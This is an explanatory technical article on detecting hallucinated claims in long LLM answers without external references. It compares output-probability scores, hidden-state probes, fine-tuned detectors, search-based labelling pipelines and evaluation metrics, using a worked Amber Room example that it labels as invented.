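# Detecting hallucinations in long answers without references: output probabilities, prompting, probing and fine-tuning

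## What a reference-free detector has to decide

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its output reads fluently whether or not it is true. Researchers call a false statement in that output a *hallucination*, and finding such statements is *hallucination detection*. The obvious method is to look up each statement. A *reference-free* detector works only from the statement and what a language model can compute about it, without consulting a search engine, database or source text when it runs.

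Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, studied this problem for long answers to broad factual questions and proposed a way of training detectors, RATE-FT. One of their example questions asks about the significance of the Amber Room, since an answer to it can easily mix real history with invented detail. Suppose a model answers as follows (the answer is made up, for illustration):

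> Andreas Schlüter designed the Amber Room. Frederick William I of Prussia gave it to Peter the Great in 1716. German soldiers took it to Königsberg in 1941. A reconstruction opened in the Catherine Palace in 1993.

The first three sentences are true, but the last has the wrong date, since the reconstruction opened in 2003. Each sentence here holds one *claim*, or checkable statement, and a good detector would pass the first three claims and flag the fourth. In practice, the detector gives each claim a score from 0 to 1, written P(factual), and labels the claim factual if the score is above some threshold.

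### One verdict per claim

If someone had asked only for the year of the reconstruction and the model had replied "1993", a single verdict would be enough. Most early work on detection dealt with answers like that. A long answer mixes true and false claims, and a single verdict on the whole doesn't tell the reader which are which.

Judging a long answer as a whole loses much of the information about its individual claims, as data from Qin and colleagues show. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, answer 200 prompts from LongFact, a collection of broad factual questions in 38 domains. They then split the answers into claims and labelled them with the help of Google Search, which gave 2,394 factual claims and 223 hallucinated ones. An answer therefore had about 13 claims on average, roughly one of them false. If the errors were independent, which is probably not quite true, about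 70% of the answers would contain at least one. A detector that judged whole answers would then have to flag most of them, even though more than 90% of the claims were factual.

Whole-answer verdicts are still common. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, built a benchmark that labels both sentences and passages, and it counts a passage as hallucinated if any sentence in it is. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets using only whole-response labels, because the datasets include code, arithmetic and tool calls as well as prose, and it is hard to define a "claim" across all of them. That's reasonable for such a broad benchmark, but a good score there doesn't show that a detector can find the bad date in the Amber Room answer. Verdicts on the parts, however, can support a verdict on the whole.

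A detector can also label *entities* (names, dates, citations) instead of claims, as Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) do in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Entities have clear boundaries in the text. In the running example, this method would flag "1993" and not the sentence around it.

### False about the world, or false to a text

"Hallucination" covers two faults that need different detectors. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) separates *factuality* hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts, from *faithfulness* hallucinations, which depart from the user's instruction, a supplied text or the rest of the output. A model that says Thomas Edison invented the telephone has made a factuality hallucination. If a passage puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region and the model's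 summary puts it in "mountain ranges", that is a faithfulness hallucination.

A claim's faithfulness and factuality can differ. If we give the model a guidebook that wrongly dates the reconstruction to 1993, the fourth claim is faithful to the guidebook but false. If the guidebook gives no date, even the correct "2003" is unfaithful, because nothing in the text supports it. A detector can check faithfulness by comparing the answer with the text the model was given, but checking factuality requires knowledge of the subject, and a reference-free detector has only what the model learned in training.

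The meanings of these terms have shifted and are still disputed. Earlier work on summarising and translation judged output only against the supplied source, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats faithfulness simply as the opposite of hallucination. The split into factuality and faithfulness is still in use, for instance in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), but *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) rejects it. *HalluLens* defines hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with its input, and treats factual error as a separate problem. Its example is a model whose training data stop in September 2023 and which, when asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, names Tokyo instead of Paris. The answer is factually wrong, but *HalluLens* doesn't count it as hallucination because it matches the training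 data.

Qin and colleagues judge answers against real-world facts, so they count the Tokyo answer as a hallucination. Readers probably care about real-world facts too, but this standard makes the detector's task harder. A detector built on the same model has the same out-of-date training data, and it's hard to see what it could compute that would reveal the Paris Games.

Results for one kind of hallucination don't carry over safely to the other. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 measures of a model's uncertainty on four datasets, one covering faithfulness to a supplied text and three covering knowledge from training. They ranked the measures on each dataset. For the same model, agreement between rankings on different datasets averaged only 0.09 to 0.13, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings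 and about 0 means unrelated ones. Every family of measures did better than chance on short factual questions, but their results were much closer to chance on the supplied-text dataset.

### What looking things up costs

Search-based checkers split an answer into claims, retrieve evidence for each one and ask a language model whether the evidence supports it. Obeso and colleagues point out that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and model calls. This is slow and expensive, and some settings have no search engine available. Still, Qin and colleagues regard the accuracy of search-based methods as an upper bound for their own reference-free detector.

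A detector is "reference-free" if it uses no references when it runs, even if its training relied on them. Qin and colleagues use Google Search once, offline, to label their training claims, and the finished detector runs without it.

### Token probabilities and entropy

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the question $x$ and the tokens so far, $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of the complete answer is the product

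$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The factor $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the *token probability* of the token the model wrote at step $t$. Under *greedy decoding*, which Qin and colleagues used to generate their answers, the model always picks the most probable token. Under other settings, it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Token probability concerns only the token that the model chose. *Entropy* measures how widely the probability spreads over all the candidates:

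$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w) \log p(w),$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as more tokens become live options.

Just before writing the last date in the running example, the model might give "1993" a probability of 0.5, "2003" 0.3 and "1979" 0.2. These numbers are invented, and each year is treated as one token for simplicity. The token probability of "1993" is then 0.5, and the entropy, with natural logarithms, is 1.03. If the model instead gives "1993" 0.9 and the other two years 0.05 each, the token probability rises to 0.9 and the entropy falls to 0.39, but the date is just as wrong. Both quantities measure how certain the model is about its next token. Whether that certainty is related to truth has to be tested by experiment.

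Token probabilities and entropies together are the *output signals*. They are cheap, since the model has to compute them anyway in order to write.

### Hidden states, and a confusion of names

To compute those probabilities, the model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a *hidden state*, a vector (a long list of numbers) that depends on the token and the text before it. The model converts the last layer's hidden state at the current position into probabilities for the next token. This conversion keeps what matters for choosing the next token, but the hidden states may well contain other information that doesn't appear in the probabilities. To extract it, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts true or false from the hidden states, without changing the model itself.

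"Internal states" can mean a model's output probabilities and entropy, or it can mean its hidden states. Qin and colleagues use the term in the first sense in their best-known finding, that a model's internal states alone don't separate factual from hallucinated claims reliably better than guessing. Su and colleagues use it in their paper's title to mean hidden states. The finding of Qin and colleagues doesn't extend to hidden states, since the same paper reports a probe on them that classifies LongFact claims with a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, where chance is 50%.

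Other authors name these categories differently. Li and colleagues call detectors that use probabilities "gray-box" and those that use hidden states "white-box". Agnimo and colleagues call both "white-box" and divide them into "logit-based" and "internal-state" methods.

Hidden states usually do better than output signals. On LongFact answers from Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues measured an AUC (defined below; chance is 0.5) of 0.74 for entropy, 0.76 for *perplexity*, which measures how improbable the chosen tokens were, and 0.85 for a simple probe on the hidden states. But the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while entropy and perplexity used none, so some of the gap may come from the labels rather than the hidden states.

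Access to a model's internals doesn't always improve detection. Azaria and Mitchell trained an early classifier on hidden layers in 2023, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that it judged sentences true or false with 71% accuracy, against 53% for asking the model. But when Su and colleagues ran that method on their own benchmark, the highest token entropy in the text detected hallucinations better than the classifier on all six models they tried, both for sentences and for whole passages. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their wider comparison, though they find that access to internals raises the best achievable performance.

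### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector judges 1,000 claims, of which 100 are hallucinated. These numbers are also invented, but the proportion is close to what Qin and colleagues found on LongFact.

| | Detector calls it factual | Detector calls it hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Hallucinated claims | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Plain accuracy is (720 + 72) / 1,000, or 79.2%. That sounds decent until you notice that a "detector" which calls everything factual would get 90%. *Balanced accuracy* removes this problem by working out the share of correct verdicts separately for the two kinds of claim and averaging them:

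$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{720}{900} + \tfrac{72}{100}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.80 + 0.72) = 76\%.$$

The detector that calls everything factual now gets 50%, as it should. Qin and colleagues report this measure throughout.

Unlike balanced accuracy, *AUC* (short for "area under the curve") doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen factual one. Suppose the three true Amber Room claims get P(factual) scores of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.60, and the false one gets 0.65. The false claim looks more suspicious than two of the three true ones, so the AUC is 2/3, or about 0.67. The balanced accuracy for the same scores ranges from 33% to 83%, depending on the threshold. At 0.68 the detector flags the false claim and one true one, and gets 83%. At 0.62 it flags only a true claim and gets 33%, and at 0.5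 it flags nothing and gets 50%.

The third measure is *recall at a fixed false positive rate*, which is the share of hallucinated items a detector catches when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags, say, 10% of the factual ones. The detector in the table has a recall of 72%, but at a false positive rate of 20%. This measure is closer to what a user experiences, and it can show differences between detectors with the same AUC. On LongFact answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues found an AUC of 0.71 both for entropy and for *semantic entropy*, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. At a 10% false positive rate, entropy caught 30% of the hallucinated entities and semantic entropy caught 39%.

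For these reasons, two similar numbers reported on LongFact do not show that an untrained score does as well as a fine-tuned model. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the model itself to act as the detector and reached a balanced accuracy of 76.1%. Obeso and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.76 for perplexity, which requires no training.

The detector in the table has a balanced accuracy of 76% at one threshold. Its AUC could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.94, depending on how it performs at other thresholds. If no other threshold does better than 76%, the upper limit falls to about 0.88. A rough conversion is possible if we assume that the scores of factual and hallucinated claims are normally distributed with equal variance. A best balanced accuracy of 76% then corresponds to an AUC of about 0.84, and an AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a best balanced accuracy of only about 69%. Real scores may not follow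 these distributions, so the figures show the direction of the error but not its exact size.

Even a perfect conversion wouldn't make the two results comparable, because the models and labels also differ. Qin and colleagues score claims in answers from Llama-3-8B, while Obeso and colleagues score entities in answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Obeso and colleagues count an entity as hallucinated when their search finds too little information to decide, whereas Qin and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated only when the search results contradict it.

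## Labelling the claims in long answers

A detector's measured accuracy is how often it agrees with a set of labels. For long answers, those labels usually come from an automatic pipeline, because checking thousands of claims by hand takes too long. The pipeline makes mistakes, which affect both the training data and the test scores.

### From a prompt to a labelled claim

Two earlier search-based pipelines established the practice of judging an answer claim by claim. Min and colleagues built FActScore in 2023 and applied it to biographies, and Wei and colleagues built SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024 to go with LongFact. FActScore measures an answer's factual precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports. The LongFact score, F1@K, also accounts for whether the answer contains enough supported claims, with K based on the length people prefer, as Bang and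 colleagues explain. Someone building a detector can ignore these scores and keep the verdicts on individual claims.

Qin and colleagues follow SAFE's steps, but they have the model that wrote the answer do all the language work. In their main experiments that is Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the Amber Room answer, the procedure would run like this:

1. The model answers the prompt, using greedy decoding.
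2. The model splits its answer into claims. The detector will see each claim without the text around it, so "A reconstruction opened in the Catherine Palace in 1993" should become "A reconstruction of the Amber Room opened in the Catherine Palace in 1993".
3. The model decides whether each claim is relevant to the prompt. A remark about Peter the Great's height would drop out here.
4. For each remaining claim, the model writes Google queries in several steps.
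5. The model reasons about whether the search results support the claim. If they do, the claim gets the label "factual", and if they contradict it, "hallucinated". The model's written reasons are kept, and they later serve as rationales in training.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JointCQ*, list missing facts, lost context and vague queries as common faults that arise in such pipelines before the verdict. They trained a model to write claims and queries together, on examples filtered for quality. When they searched for the claims themselves instead of using the model's queries, the pipeline's F1 score for hallucinations (which combines precision and recall) fell by 4.82 points. How the queries are written therefore affects the labels. In their main experiments, Qin and colleagues write queries using an 8-billion-parameter model with no special training for the task.

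### The size of the dataset and its split

The 2,394 factual and 223 hallucinated claims mentioned earlier came from a pilot on 200 prompts. Qin and colleagues kept all the hallucinated claims and randomly drew an equal number of factual ones to balance the set. They then ran the procedure on all of LongFact, which "yields 2,711 factual and hallucinated claims". They used 70% of these for training, 20% for validation (choosing thresholds and other settings) and 10% for testing.

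The published paper and the preprint by Qin and colleagues use the same wording, which doesn't make clear whether 2,711 is the total number of claims or the number in each class. It can't be every claim that the procedure labelled, because Obeso and colleagues put LongFact at 2,280 prompts, which at the pilot's rate would give about 27,300 factual claims and 2,540 hallucinated ones. That makes 2,711 a plausible number of hallucinated claims. It is also an odd number, so it can't be the total of two equal classes. The most likely reading is 2,711 claims of each kind, or 5,422 altogether, but this is only an inference from the arithmetic.

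The difference affects how precise the results are. If there are 5,422 claims in total, the test set has about 542, and a balanced accuracy near 76% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If there are 2,711 in total and the classes are roughly equal, the test set has 271 and the standard error is about 2.6 points.

Qin and colleagues also don't say whether they kept all the claims from an answer on the same side of the training/test split. They describe a split of claims, which suggests they didn't. If they shuffled 5,422 claims from 2,280 answers, roughly four in five test claims would come from an answer that also has claims in the training set (assuming the claims are spread randomly over the answers). Suppose the Amber Room answer gives the date 1993 in one sentence and mentions "the 1993 reopening" in another. A detector trained on one of these claims, with the label "hallucinated",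 could get the other right by remembering the date. This would inflate the scores of probes and fine-tuned models, but not those of methods that only prompt the model.

Obeso and colleagues avoid this by setting aside 2,000 whole prompts for testing. But LongFact++, their extension of LongFact, includes 1,000 narrow topics with 20 questions each, so closely related questions may still appear in both the training and test sets.

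### When the model judges its own claims

SAFE, as Bang and colleagues describe it, uses a separate model, GPT-3.5-turbo, as its judge. Qin and colleagues instead have the model under test judge the search results. When they extended the work to Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each model labelled its own claims. Each model therefore has its own test set and labeller, so a gap between two models' scores may partly come from differences in label quality.

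Self-judging could also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose Llama-3-8B wrote "1993" because it learned the wrong date in training. If the search returns unclear snippets, the model may rely on the same wrong date when it judges the claim and label it "supported". A detector built on Llama-3-8B will probably call the claim factual too, and the test will count that as correct. A separate judge would still make mistakes, but somewhat different ones.

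Qin and colleagues report no comparison between their labels and human ones. They treat the search-based labels as ground truth, which is why they can call search an upper bound for their detector. Automatic labels can be very good when the judge has better information. In *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers and gave the judge both the answer and the supporting evidence. People agreed with 97.42% of its hallucination labels and 99.02% of its non-hallucination labels. LongFact has no answer key, so the judge has to depend on its search results.

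### Mistakes in search

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) introduces BAFE, a rival checker that agrees with human annotators more often than SAFE does. The paper also describes two mistakes by SAFE, which uses only the short snippets that Google returns. SAFE marked the claim that Antonio Gasalla appeared in numerous plays as unsupported because the snippets didn't make this explicit, even though several paragraphs of his Wikipedia article support it. SAFE also accepted the claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations, after its five queries returned repetitive and misleading snippets.

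Qin and colleagues label a claim as hallucinated only if the search results contradict it, so their labels should contain fewer mistakes like the one about Gasalla. This rule doesn't make mistakes like the one about *City of God* less likely.

The choice of search source seems to matter more for unsupported claims than for supported ones. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia retriever in SAFE. The modified version's claim counts correlated with the original's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. These correlations don't measure agreement on individual claims, because two checkers can find similar numbers of unsupported claims but disagree about which ones they are.

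Xu and colleagues tested their search-based checker on ANAH, a dataset with its own sentence labels. The checker classified 80.14% of the English sentences correctly, not counting those it couldn't verify. The questions and models differ from those of Qin and colleagues, but the result is a reason not to assume search is always accurate.

A detector that runs without search still depends on search results, because one model assigned its training labels using the results available on one date. Bang and colleagues consider LongFact suited to checking answers against current information, so an outdated answer like the Tokyo one would be labelled hallucinated.

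The searching also takes many queries, even though it happens only once per model. If Qin and colleagues used five queries per claim, as SAFE does, labelling the roughly 30,000 claims from one model would take about 150,000 queries. They repeated the labelling for each new model, although Obeso and colleagues found that labels for one model's answers can be used to train detectors for another.

### Labelling entities inside the text

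Obeso and colleagues give the whole answer to Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which can search the web. Claude marks the names, dates, quantities and citations in the answer, looks them up and labels each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity has to be right in its context as well as real, so 1993 is an error because it is the wrong year for the reconstruction.

The pipeline discards any marked text that doesn't match the answer word for word. This guards against hallucinations by Claude itself, which might, for example, flag an investment amount that isn't in the answer. The labels on the remaining entities may still be wrong.

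To check the labels, a person looked up 50 of the entities without seeing Claude's verdicts, and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Because the sample is small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 71% to 92%. This check also can't reveal errors that Claude failed to mark.

To test the labelling pipeline, Obeso and colleagues had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages as conversational text and insert false details, such as wrong dates, wrong numbers and misattributed quotes, at recorded places. In 100 of these texts, the pipeline found 729 of the 904 inserted errors (80.6%). It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it marked in unaltered text. Obeso and colleagues think these results may be too favourable, since facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to check than the hallucinations models produce on their own.

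Claude missed 175 errors, all because it failed to mark them. Whenever it marked a span that contained a planted error, it gave the right label. Obeso and colleagues score their detectors only on marked entities, so a detector's score doesn't drop when it misses an error that Claude left unmarked.

Replacing Claude 4 Sonnet with the stronger Claude Opus 4 as the annotator raised the measured AUC by only about 0.01 on 224 answers. This is somewhat reassuring, though two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

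### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the Amber Room answer cites a journal article that doesn't exist. A search won't find the article, but it probably won't find anything that contradicts the citation either.

Obeso and colleagues would count the citation as hallucinated. Qin and colleagues wouldn't, and they presumably leave it out, since they describe only supported and contradicted claims. Xu and colleagues would label it "Unverifiable", and they count such claims as not hallucinated in their main scores.

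Obeso and colleagues' rule correctly labels an invented article as a hallucination. But it also labels obscure truths as hallucinations, and a detector trained on these labels may learn to flag any obscure claim. Qin and colleagues' rule avoids this but leaves out inventions that no source contradicts. Their detector's training data may therefore have included few fabricated citations, which are among the errors a reader would most like it to catch.

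### Sentence, claim or entity

The sentence "Frederick William I of Prussia gave it to Peter the Great in 1716" contains a giver, a recipient and a year. If only the year were wrong, labelling the whole sentence false wouldn't show where the error was. Readers also need the previous sentence to know what "it" refers to. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) point out both problems in *FactSelfCheck* and add that one false fact can appear in several sentences. They break text into triples such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). In their correction experiment, a list of false facts raised the factual content of answers by 35.5%, compared with 10.6% for a list of false sentences.

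Claims and triples can capture false relationships between real things. "Peter the Great gave the Amber Room to Frederick William I" is false, although both men and the room existed, and it isn't obvious which entity to label. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their annotator sometimes marks a longer stretch to deal with it, such as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". Most marked spans are short, with a median of five tokens, but about one in ten is 13 tokens or longer, and some of the marked "entities" are really claims.

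Entities are easier than claims to match to the tokens the model wrote, because claims are paraphrases. This doesn't matter for a detector that takes the claim itself as input, as Qin and colleagues' prompted and fine-tuned detectors do. But a detector that uses token probabilities from the original answer needs the passage the claim came from. Qin and colleagues prompt the model to copy out that passage exactly, but they don't report how often it succeeds.

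Two claims can be mixed up even when the copy is perfect. "Frederick William I gave the Amber Room to Peter the Great" and "The gift took place in 1716" both come from the same sentence, so if the model gave "1716" a low probability, that may also count against the claim about the giver. Xu and colleagues match each claim to the most similar sentence in the answer and drop the match if the similarity is too low. This is enough for scoring sentences, but it loses the finer detail that claims were supposed to provide.

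### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a balanced test set has 10% of its labels flipped at random, equally in both classes, and a detector is really right 80% of the time. It agrees with the label when it is right and the label is correct, or when it is wrong and the label is wrong too:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

The detector scores 74%. A perfect detector would score 90%, and guessing would still score 50%. Gaps between detectors also shrink, so a real gap of 5 points appears as 4. Random noise of this kind makes every useful detector look worse than it is, but on average it doesn't change their ranking.

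Real labelling errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly between the two classes. In Qin and colleagues' pilot, factual claims outnumbered hallucinated ones by more than ten to one before balancing. If the judge had wrongly marked 2% of some 2,400 true claims as contradicted, about 48 of the 223 "hallucinated" claims, more than a fifth, would be true. Balancing the classes afterwards would keep all 48 mistakes and discard most of the correctly labelled factual claims. A detector that is right 80% of the time would again score about 74%.

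Both calculations assume that the detector's mistakes are independent of the judge's. If the same model does both jobs, their mistakes may well coincide. If 10% of the labels in the balanced set are wrong, and the detector makes all of the judge's mistakes plus an equal number of its own, it is still right 80% of the time but now agrees with 90% of the labels.

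## Scoring claims by token probability and entropy

Token probabilities and entropies take little computation to obtain, but a claim spans many tokens, so their values must be combined into a single score. Qin and colleagues tried many ways of combining them and concluded that none separates factual from hallucinated claims reliably better than guessing. Other researchers have found a weak but real signal in the same quantities, in some cases using prompts from the same dataset.

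### Turning token values into a score

Suppose the passage behind a claim has $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole passage, but this product shrinks as the passage gets longer. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36, and forty give 0.13. Averages mostly avoid this problem, and Qin and colleagues tried both the arithmetic mean $A$ and the geometric mean $G$:

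$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad G = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big).$$

Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big) = \frac{1}{G}.$$

A geometric mean of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a perplexity of 1.25. Some papers, including the one by Qin and colleagues, call $G$ itself "perplexity". This doesn't affect a detector's AUC, since low $G$ and high perplexity identify the same claims.

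An average over the whole passage can drown out one doubtful token, so Qin and colleagues also averaged only the least certain tokens. If we sort the probabilities from lowest to highest, $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots$, this score is

$$L_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_{(i)},$$

with $K$ = 1, 3 or 5. In another version, $K$ is 5%, 10% or 15% of the tokens in the passage. They did the same with entropy, where the least certain tokens are the ones with the highest values. Finally, they tried keeping only the tokens that belong to entities, since words like "the" and "of" carry little information about whether a claim is true.

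Computing these eight averages for each of the two signals, with and without the restriction to entities, gives up to 32 scores. Many of them overlap. In a 20-token passage, for example, 5% is one token and 15% is three, so those two versions are identical to $K$ = 1 and $K$ = 3.

The table below gives some of these scores for three invented claims, each 20 tokens long. In the false claim, the date has a probability of 0.30 and every other token has 0.95. In one of the true claims, a verb has 0.20 and every other token has 0.95. In the other true claim, every token has 0.90.

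| Score | False claim, doubtful date | True claim, doubtful verb | True claim, no doubtful token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.918 | 0.913 | 0.900 |
| Geometric mean | 0.897 | 0.879 | 0.900 |
| Lowest token | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Mean of lowest 3 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Mean of lowest 5 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Lowest entity token | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

A useful score would be lowest for the false claim. The arithmetic mean is highest for it, because 19 high-probability tokens outweigh the low-probability date. The minimum token probability reflects the doubtful date, but it is even lower for the claim with the uncertain verb. A verb can get a probability of 0.20 just because the model could have written "gave", "presented", "sent" or "handed over". If the model samples its tokens at random, it may also have picked an unusual verb by chance. Only the entity score ranks all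 three claims correctly, so restricting the scores to entities looks like the obvious fix.

### The pilot on 446 claims

Qin and colleagues calculated these scores for the 223 factual and 223 hallucinated claims from their pilot. Neither probability nor entropy reliably predicted which claims were factual. They suspected unimportant tokens were the cause, but the scores restricted to entities showed much the same pattern.

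They state this conclusion without giving an AUC or an accuracy for each score, so it isn't clear whether the best one was at 0.50 or slightly above. With 223 claims of each kind, the AUC of a useless score has a standard error of about 0.027, so they could easily have mistaken a true AUC of about 0.53 for chance. But they should have noticed an AUC of 0.62, which would be more than four standard errors above chance.

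### Why a probable claim can be false

Qin and colleagues attribute the failure to token probabilities reflecting confidence in how a claim is worded, rather than in whether it is correct. The argument comes from Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues' earlier paper, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024). They imagine adding a synonym of an existing option to a multiple-choice test. A sensible model would split its probability between the two, so each would look less likely even though the model's confidence in the answer would be unchanged.

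Free text can allow many more synonyms. Suppose a model is 90% confident that Frederick William I gave the Amber Room to Peter the Great, and has six equally likely ways of writing this. Each wording gets a probability of 0.15. If the model is only 40% confident of another claim that has just one natural wording, that wording gets 0.40, so a detector that ranks claims by probability will rank the less likely claim higher. Averaging over tokens doesn't fix this. If both passages have ten tokens, their geometric means are 0.83 and 0.91, so the less likely claim still ranks higher.

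Scoring only entities reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it, because names have variants too. The model could have written "Peter I" or "the Tsar" instead of "Peter the Great".

Kapoor and colleagues tested perplexity on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They removed the answer options, had models write their own answers and used a stronger model to mark them. Perplexity generally didn't predict whether an answer was correct, and it was no better a predictor for more capable models. When the answer options were included, the probability of the chosen option predicted correctness well, and it did so better for more capable models. As Qin and colleagues note, this agrees with their result, but each question has one known answer, so the experiment doesn't test claims inside a long text.

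A model can also assign high probability to a false claim, which is probably a worse problem than wording. If it assigns high probability to the wrong date for the reconstruction, every paraphrase of the claim will contain that date, and the claim will still look true even if we add up the probabilities of all the paraphrases perfectly.

Token probabilities can also be extreme for reasons unrelated to evidence. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin. Both answered "heads" in every run, with a token probability of almost 1, and adding the word "fair" to the prompt barely changed this. The token probability measures how likely the model is to write "heads", so it shouldn't be read as the model's estimate of the odds that a coin lands heads.

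Long answers make confident errors more likely, because the model conditions each token on everything it has already written. Once the Amber Room answer has given the date as 1993, a later mention of "the 1993 reopening" will get a high probability even if the model was unsure of the date the first time. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a whole biography to match. When asked about the profession in a separate session, the same model gave inconsistent answers. The later parts of the biography didn't show this uncertainty, because their tokens followed naturally from the mistake.

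### Results that point the other way

By contrast, Manakul, Liusie and Gales found in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), which is better known for a method based on sampling further answers, that token probabilities correlate well with the factuality of sentences from biographies written by GPT-3. Qin and colleagues point out that they tried many more scores than *SelfCheckGPT*, which used only an average over all tokens and the single least certain token. But their wider set included both of those scores and neither worked, so the extra scores can't explain the disagreement.

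The results of Obeso and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the pilot, since they also used prompts from LongFact and a very similar model. They report these AUCs for the two output signals:

| Test set | Perplexity, Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity, Llama-3.3-70B | Entropy, Llama-3.1-8B | Entropy, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| LongFact++ | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
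| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

For "perplexity" in this table, Obeso and colleagues calculate $1/p_i$ for each token in an entity and take the largest value, rather than using the average defined above. This is the reciprocal of the lowest token probability, so it ranks entities exactly as the "lowest entity token" score does. Their entropy score is likewise the highest entropy of any token in the entity. Qin and colleagues describe the same two quantities, restricted to entity tokens with $K$ = 1, and found them no better than guessing, so the formulas can't explain the difference between the two papers' results.

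The high numbers for TriviaQA call for some caution because Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. This removes the questions on which the model wavers between right and wrong answers, which are probably the hardest for an uncertainty score. It may also explain part of the contrast with Kapoor and colleagues, who found that perplexity did poorly on short answers.

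### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Sample size is an unlikely explanation, because a true AUC of 0.74 in the pilot would have been almost nine standard errors above chance.

Token matching could account for more, since Qin and colleagues, unlike Obeso and colleagues, have to recover the passage each claim came from. But if we treat the scores of mismatched claims as random, the matching would have to fail for about 80% of claims to lower an AUC of 0.76 to 0.55. That seems high, though overlap between claims from the same sentence would also make their scores harder to tell apart.

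Label errors would have a similar effect. If a fifth of the "hallucinated" claims in the pilot were true, an AUC of 0.76 would fall to about 0.71. If half of the passages were also mismatched, the AUC would fall to about 0.60. So a few moderate faults of this kind might together hide most of the signal, although no single one looks big enough to do so.

The difference between claims and entities may matter too. When a claim states a false relationship between real things, the model might give each name a high probability, and even a perfect entity score would miss the error. Obeso and colleagues mostly mark single names, dates and numbers, where an error is more likely to coincide with an uncertain token. Their hallucinated spans may also be longer on average than their other spans, because the longer phrases they mark often contain errors of relationship. A longer span has more chances to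 contain an improbable token, so some of their AUC could come from length alone.

The labelling rule may also favour the output signals. Unlike Qin and colleagues, Obeso and colleagues count unverifiable items as hallucinated, and models are plausibly less certain about obscure things. One of their spans is a journal reference with volume and page numbers. If a model invents such a reference, almost any digit is plausible, so the entropy there should be high. However, the LongFact++ results are some evidence against this explanation, because that test set deliberately includes prompts that ask for citations and the AUCs on it are about the same as on LongFact.

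None of these papers tests any of the explanations. A study could help by scoring the same answers both by claim and by entity, with the same judge and the same rule for unverifiable statements.

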